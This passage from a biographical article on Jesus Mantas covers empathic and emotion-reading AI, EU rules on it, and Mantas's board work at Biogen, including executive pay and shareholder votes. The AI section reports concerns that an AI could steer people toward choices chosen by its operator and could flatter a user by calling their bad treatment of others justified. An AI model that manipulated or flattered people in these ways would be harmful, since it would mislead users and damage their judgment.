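In Dialani's version, people make most decisions unconsciously and then find reasons for them. The article cites Gerald Zaltman of Harvard Business School, who estimated that 95 per cent of buying decisions are unconscious. People also often choose a worse option because it is easier. AI that responds to emotion could make the better option the easy one, and could help people notice their own biases and understand each other. This would require designers to take great care, ethical AI to become a global priority, and society to invest even more in human intelligence than in artificial intelligence.

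That 95 per cent seems impossible to measure, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Pension schemes that enrol employees unless they opt out already work on the same principle, and many people are better off for it.

One difficulty is that the company paying for the system usually decides which option is better. In the World Economic Forum's *Why artificial intelligence is learning emotional intelligence* (2018), an IBM consultant describes using design to make people adopt technology and "behave exactly how we intend". The article's main image is an optical illusion in which two identical squares look different because of their surroundings. According to the article, emotionally intelligent people can persuade others to see the preferred choice as the darker square. The consultant wanted to teach AI this skill and saw it as a source of delight and productivity. A salesperson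 could use the same method to sell someone a loan they can't afford. Dialani asks for care and responsibility but doesn't require the system to tell people that it is steering them.

The EU's AI Act now bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Much ordinary persuasion falls below that threshold.

Another objection is that a machine can only imitate empathy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* that language models reproduce the form of an inner life without having one, because they learn from text in which people write "I decided". He says people then imagine that the inner life is there. In Brodsky's *The workplace learns to feel*, an article that IBM itself published in September 2025, the computer scientist Aniket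 Bera calls such convincing imitation "empathy theater".

Imitation may still be useful. *In praise of empathic AI* describes a study in which licensed health professionals compared answers to medical questions on Reddit and preferred ChatGPT's to those of verified doctors, for both quality and bedside manner. But the paper also notes that such raters are disinterested third parties, whose opinion may differ from a worried patient's. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, the philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke add that feeling understood depends partly on attitude. Someone convinced that another person can't see the world as they do won't feel understood, even if that person can.

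However, Mantas's claim about human evolution requires AI to make people kinder, not just to sound kind. A chatbot could even make people less kind. Nick Haber, a Stanford researcher interviewed by Brodsky, worries that a chatbot might tell a user who has treated someone horribly that this was justified. Magy Seif El-Nasr, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, warns of overreliance and loneliness.

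Haber's own projects are closer to what Mantas had in mind, because they are meant to improve how people treat each other. Haber helped to develop a wearable device that teaches autistic children to recognise emotions, and is now testing AI agents that join workplace chats and point out when colleagues have ignored someone's message. Brodsky reports the aims of this work but no measured gains in empathy, so the central claim of Mantas's essay remains unproven.

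Empathic AI also raises a worry about jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, ethics and empathy*, a 2024 book chapter, observes that employers have begun to value skills such as empathy because they give people an advantage over computers. Empathic AI is meant to imitate those skills. Mantas wrote about extending human abilities, but an employer could use the same technology to replace a call-centre worker.

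All of this depends on a machine's ability to recognize what someone is feeling. Bera's team is testing an assistant for office meetings that detects slumped posture and wandering eyes, then suggests a change of pace. But Bera warns that such systems can misread neurodivergent people and people from other cultures. Tired and bored employees may also sit the same way, and a manager who sees only the system's output can't tell them apart.

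Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in offices and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and posture. Bera's meeting assistant would probably be illegal in a European office if it inferred boredom or frustration, but Haber's agents probably wouldn't be, because they work from written messages. Mantas's essay came out years before the Act, and a company following the essay in Europe today would have to leave out much of the emotion-reading at work.

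### Views since leaving IBM

According to the directors' association NACD, Mantas now advises on AI and sits on the association's board. That gives Mantas an audience of directors for advice on overseeing AI, but NACD's biography doesn't say what the advice is. The Marque's list of press coverage of Mantas includes nothing on AI later than *Seven bets*. There is therefore no good basis for saying whether Mantas's views have changed since Mantas retired in 2025.

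Mantas's comment on the 2022 study and the AI chapter of *Seven bets* also do not mention loss of control over AI, catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making advanced systems pursue the goals people intend. The risks in *Seven bets* are legal risks for companies: fraud, privacy, copyright and regulation. Both texts are short and written for business readers, so these omissions are weak evidence of what Mantas thinks about the larger dangers.

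IBM has since described a wider range of risks. In its 2025 report, the IBM Institute for Business Value drew on the AI Ethics Board's research into AI agents, which complete tasks without constant supervision. The board's concerns included agents that choose their own tools and take actions nobody can reverse. The institute recommended human approval for critical decisions, limits on what an agent can access, and live monitoring. Mantas, who had served on the board, has not said publicly whether they took part in this research, and neither has IBM.

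## Service on the boards of Biogen and other organisations

In 2019, Mantas joined the board of Biogen, which is known for its work on Alzheimer's disease, and kept the seat after leaving IBM. The board appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy and risk. Shareholders elect its members every year, and most are independent directors, who don't work for the company and meet the stock exchange's rules on financial and family ties. Mantas was an outsider at Biogen, whereas at IBM they had helped to oversee their own employer's AI.

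### Mantas's expertise and the oversight of AI

In its 2025 proxy statement, Biogen credits Mantas with more than 30 years' experience in global operations, information technology, data science and AI. It also mentions risk management, culture change and succession planning. Mantas is the only one of the 11 board nominees whose biography mentions AI. The company's chart of directors' skills has no category for AI, and the nearest is cybersecurity, which Biogen credits to Mantas and three others. The chart doesn't list finance, drug development or scientific research among his skills.

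Biogen's full board oversees AI, information technology, privacy and cybersecurity. A committee of senior executives identifies the company's greatest risks and the controls on them, and presents the results to the board in detail once a year. If a research team wanted to use AI to choose patients for a drug trial, for example, executives would have to assess the risk, and the directors would have to check that they had done it properly.

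This arrangement makes every director responsible for AI, including those who know little about it. Mantas can explain the subject to the others but has only one vote. The full board met eight times in 2024 and also had to deal with drug safety, pricing, research and litigation, so AI can't have taken up much of its time. Mantas spoke as a Biogen director when promoting the World Economic Forum's toolkit for boards. But Biogen doesn't say which uses of AI the directors discussed or whether they changed any of them, so Mantas's influence on the company's AI is unknown.

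### Independence while at IBM

For about six years Mantas was both a Biogen director and an IBM executive. Biogen's 2025 finding that ten of its 11 directors were independent doesn't cover that period, because Mantas had already left IBM. However, a 2024 speaker biography on the website of the law firm Mayer Brown lists Mantas's IBM job and describes Mantas as an independent director and chair of Biogen's pay committee. Nasdaq, where Biogen's shares trade, requires every member of a pay committee to be independent, so the board must have judged that Mantas qualified.

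Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who is an executive officer of a supplier loses independence if the company's payments exceed 5 per cent of the supplier's revenue. IBM has revenue of more than $60 billion, so the limit would be over $3 billion a year, and Biogen could have hired it for a large consulting project without coming near that amount. A shareholder might still want to know about such a contract, since the director approving the chief executive's pay would work for a firm that the chief executive could hire.

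Mantas's retirement should have triggered another review by Biogen's board. Biogen's directors submit a resignation in advance, and the board decides whether to accept it if a director's main job changes materially. The board renominated Mantas in April 2025, so it evidently wanted them to stay.

### Chairing the pay committee

Mantas chairs the Compensation and Management Development Committee, which had four members at the end of 2024 and met six times that year. It approves the pay of Biogen's senior executives, except for the chief executive, whose pay it recommends to the full board. The committee also recommends the outside directors' pay, runs the bonus and share plans, reviews succession plans and oversees workplace problems such as harassment and retaliation.

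The previous known chair was Robert Pangia. Biogen (2021) announced in April that he would retire at the annual meeting on 2 June. Mantas probably took over then or later, and had done so by 2024. The Mayer Brown biography also lists Mantas as a member of the Audit Committee, which oversees the accounts, but Mantas had left it by the end of 2024, a year in which Biogen changed the membership of its committees.

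### The vote on pay in 2025

Large US companies regularly hold a "say-on-pay" vote, in which shareholders approve or reject the previous year's executive pay. The result doesn't bind the board. More than 95 per cent supported Biogen's pay in 2024. A year later, according to Biogen's *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that reports the result, there were 78.5 million votes for and 37.1 million against, or 67.9 per cent support. (Percentages here leave out abstentions.)

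The filing gives no reasons for the votes, but the most obvious possible reason is the pay of the chief executive, Christopher Viehbacher. The investor-data site Simply Wall St lists it as $30 million for 2022, $4 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. Shareholders approved pay for 2023 almost unanimously, while nearly a third of the votes went against pay for 2024.

The sixfold rise is partly an effect of how companies report pay. According to Fintool, a financial-data service, the award Viehbacher received on joining in 2022 consisted of $11.2 million in options, $16.8 million in shares tied to performance, and $2 million in shares to match $2 million of stock he bought. All $30 million counted as pay for 2022, although he had to wait up to three years for it. Spreading it evenly over the three following years would bring his totals to about $14 million for 2023 and $34 million for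 2024, which is a rise of less than threefold but to a higher figure.

This calculation also supports the critics' case. In 2024 Viehbacher received a new long-term award worth $16.25 million while his joining award still had more than a year to run. According to Fintool's breakdown of the 2024 plan, 40 per cent was in shares that depend only on staying at the company, or about $6.5 million for Viehbacher. Biogen's performance made this harder to defend. Some of its 2022 performance shares paid nothing because its shareholder return ranked in the bottom quarter of its comparison group, and its annual profit was lower in 2024 than in 2022, according to Simply Wall St.

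Biogen had defended its pay practices in the proxy statement before the vote, saying that more than 90 per cent of the chief executive's pay was variable, that bonuses and long-term awards were capped, and that it compared its pay with that of companies competing for the same people. It could also cite the new drug launches and a cost-cutting programme expected to save about $1 billion by the end of 2025.

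The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it can only be right if "variable" pay includes shares that vest over time. Their value moves with the share price, but Viehbacher gets them whether or not he meets a target. Biogen can better defend its pay by pointing to the performance shares that paid nothing, since such awards are meant to pay nothing after poor returns. The options Viehbacher received on joining were also worth much less than their reported value suggests. They let him buy shares at $301.85, but figures in *Biogen Inc* (2026), a page on the governance-data site Boardroom Alpha, imply a share price of only about $265, even after a strong year.

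The joining award therefore looks easier to defend than the 2024 grant. Reported pay measures what the committee chose to offer, and low payouts later don't show that the offer was sensible. Mantas's committee and the full board were responsible for the size of the new award, which was made before the results of the old one were known.

### Recovery in 2026

Support recovered to 93.9 per cent in June 2026. Biogen's *Form 8-K* (2026) records 114.2 million votes for and 7.5 million against. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary of the 2026 proxy statement, discussions with shareholders informed changes to pay for 2026, and the committee promised to consider the vote in future decisions. The summary doesn't list the changes.

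Biogen's critics may have got what they wanted, but the timing makes it hard to be sure. The vote was mainly about pay for 2025, so the changes for 2026 gave shareholders a reason to trust the committee but no results to judge yet. Biogen's shares had also done far better. Boardroom Alpha put their one-year return at 54.6 per cent, and investors tend to complain less about a chief executive's pay after gains that large.

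### Was it a verdict on Mantas?

Mantas won re-election with 80.7 per cent of the vote in 2025 and 83.5 per cent in 2026. These shares are low for an uncontested election. Shareholders angry about pay have reason to vote against the chair of the pay committee, but several other directors did no better. The table gives the share of votes against each director, with committee membership as of April 2025.

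| Director | Joined board | Pay committee | Against, 2025 | Against, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jesus Mantas | 2019 | Chair | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Eric Rowinsky | 2010 | Yes | 21.4% | 23.2% |
| Caroline Dorsa | 2010 | No | 22.0% | Did not stand |
| Maria Freire | 2021 | Yes | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| Susan Langer | 2023 | Yes | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| William Hawkins | 2019 | No | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Stephen Sherwin | 2010 | No | 17.3% | 15.4% |
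| Menelas Pangalos | 2025 | Yes | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Lloyd Minor | 2024 | No | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Monish Patolawala | 2024 | No | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Christopher Viehbacher | 2022 | No (chief executive) | 0.8% | 0.6% |

In 2025, Hawkins and Sherwin, who weren't on the pay committee, drew slightly more opposition than Freire and Langer, who were. Pangalos joined the committee in January 2025 and drew almost none. This is weak evidence for that year, because he arrived after the committee had made the 2024 awards, but he again drew almost no opposition in 2026. Mantas drew only about 2.7 million more votes against in 2025 and 2.2 million more in 2026 than Langer, the least opposed of the longer-serving outside directors. The difference was roughly two percentage points each time.

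The vote totals show that pay cannot be the whole explanation. In 2026, shareholders cast 20.1 million votes against Mantas but only 7.5 million against executive pay. Even if all the votes against pay and all the abstentions on it came from opponents of Mantas, at least 12.4 million votes supported the pay but opposed the director chiefly responsible for it. In 2025, by contrast, shareholders cast at least 14.5 million votes against the pay but for Mantas.

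A large group of shareholders apparently had another objection, which involved the outside directors who had joined by 2023. Length of service alone can't explain it, since Langer had served only two years by the 2025 meeting. Nor were these shareholders opposing the whole leadership, because Viehbacher got nearly unanimous support. In 2023 the board dropped a policy that required directors to offer their resignations at a certain age and chose to aim for an average tenure of ten years or less. Investors who disliked this change might have opposed the outside directors then in office, but this is a guess based on the date, and Biogen's filings don't connect the change to the votes.

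A single large investor could have cast most of the opposing votes. The opposition common to the longer-serving outside directors was just under 20 million votes in 2025 and about 18 million in 2026. Primecap, an investment manager, held 15.2 million shares, according to Boardroom Alpha. The separate entries for Fidelity's parent company, FMR, add up to about the same number, and those for Vanguard to 16.2 million. That leaves at least three candidates, though many smaller investors may instead have followed the same voting policy. US mutual funds have to publish how they vote, so their voting records would be a better guide than the size of their holdings.

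Rowinsky and Dorsa drew the most opposition in 2025, more than Mantas. Dorsa chaired the board and its governance committee, which chooses nominees, and Rowinsky sat on both that committee and the pay committee. Both had served since 2010, but so had Sherwin, who drew less opposition. Dorsa has since retired, and Biogen named Freire as its new chair in February 2026. Mantas may have lost a couple of percentage points for chairing the pay committee, but any pay committee chair who had joined the board when he did would probably have faced most of the same opposition.

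### Other boards and advisory posts

Biogen's was the only listed company board Mantas sat on until July 2025, when they joined the board of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF). IFF describes Mantas as a technology and management consulting executive with broad experience of corporate governance. There is no public account of Mantas's part in any use of AI at IFF, such as searching for new ingredients or planning production. Holding two seats isn't unusual at Biogen, where six of the other nominees in 2025 sat on at least one more public company's board.

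In October 2025 Mantas joined the board of the directors' association NACD. IFF also lists him as a member of the advisory council of Nasdaq's Center for Board Excellence. Both posts concern the general work of boards, which now includes overseeing AI.

The Mayer Brown biography lists Mantas in 2024 as a board member of two non-profits, HITEC, a network of Hispanic technology executives, and NACME, which supports engineering students from under-represented groups. Both posts continue an interest in who gets to work in technology, which Mantas had pursued at IBM as co-chair of its Hispanic Diversity Council.

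Mantas is a trustee of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the post of his most directly concerned with AI. The foundation funds work that applies AI and data to public problems, and its trustees oversee this charitable spending.
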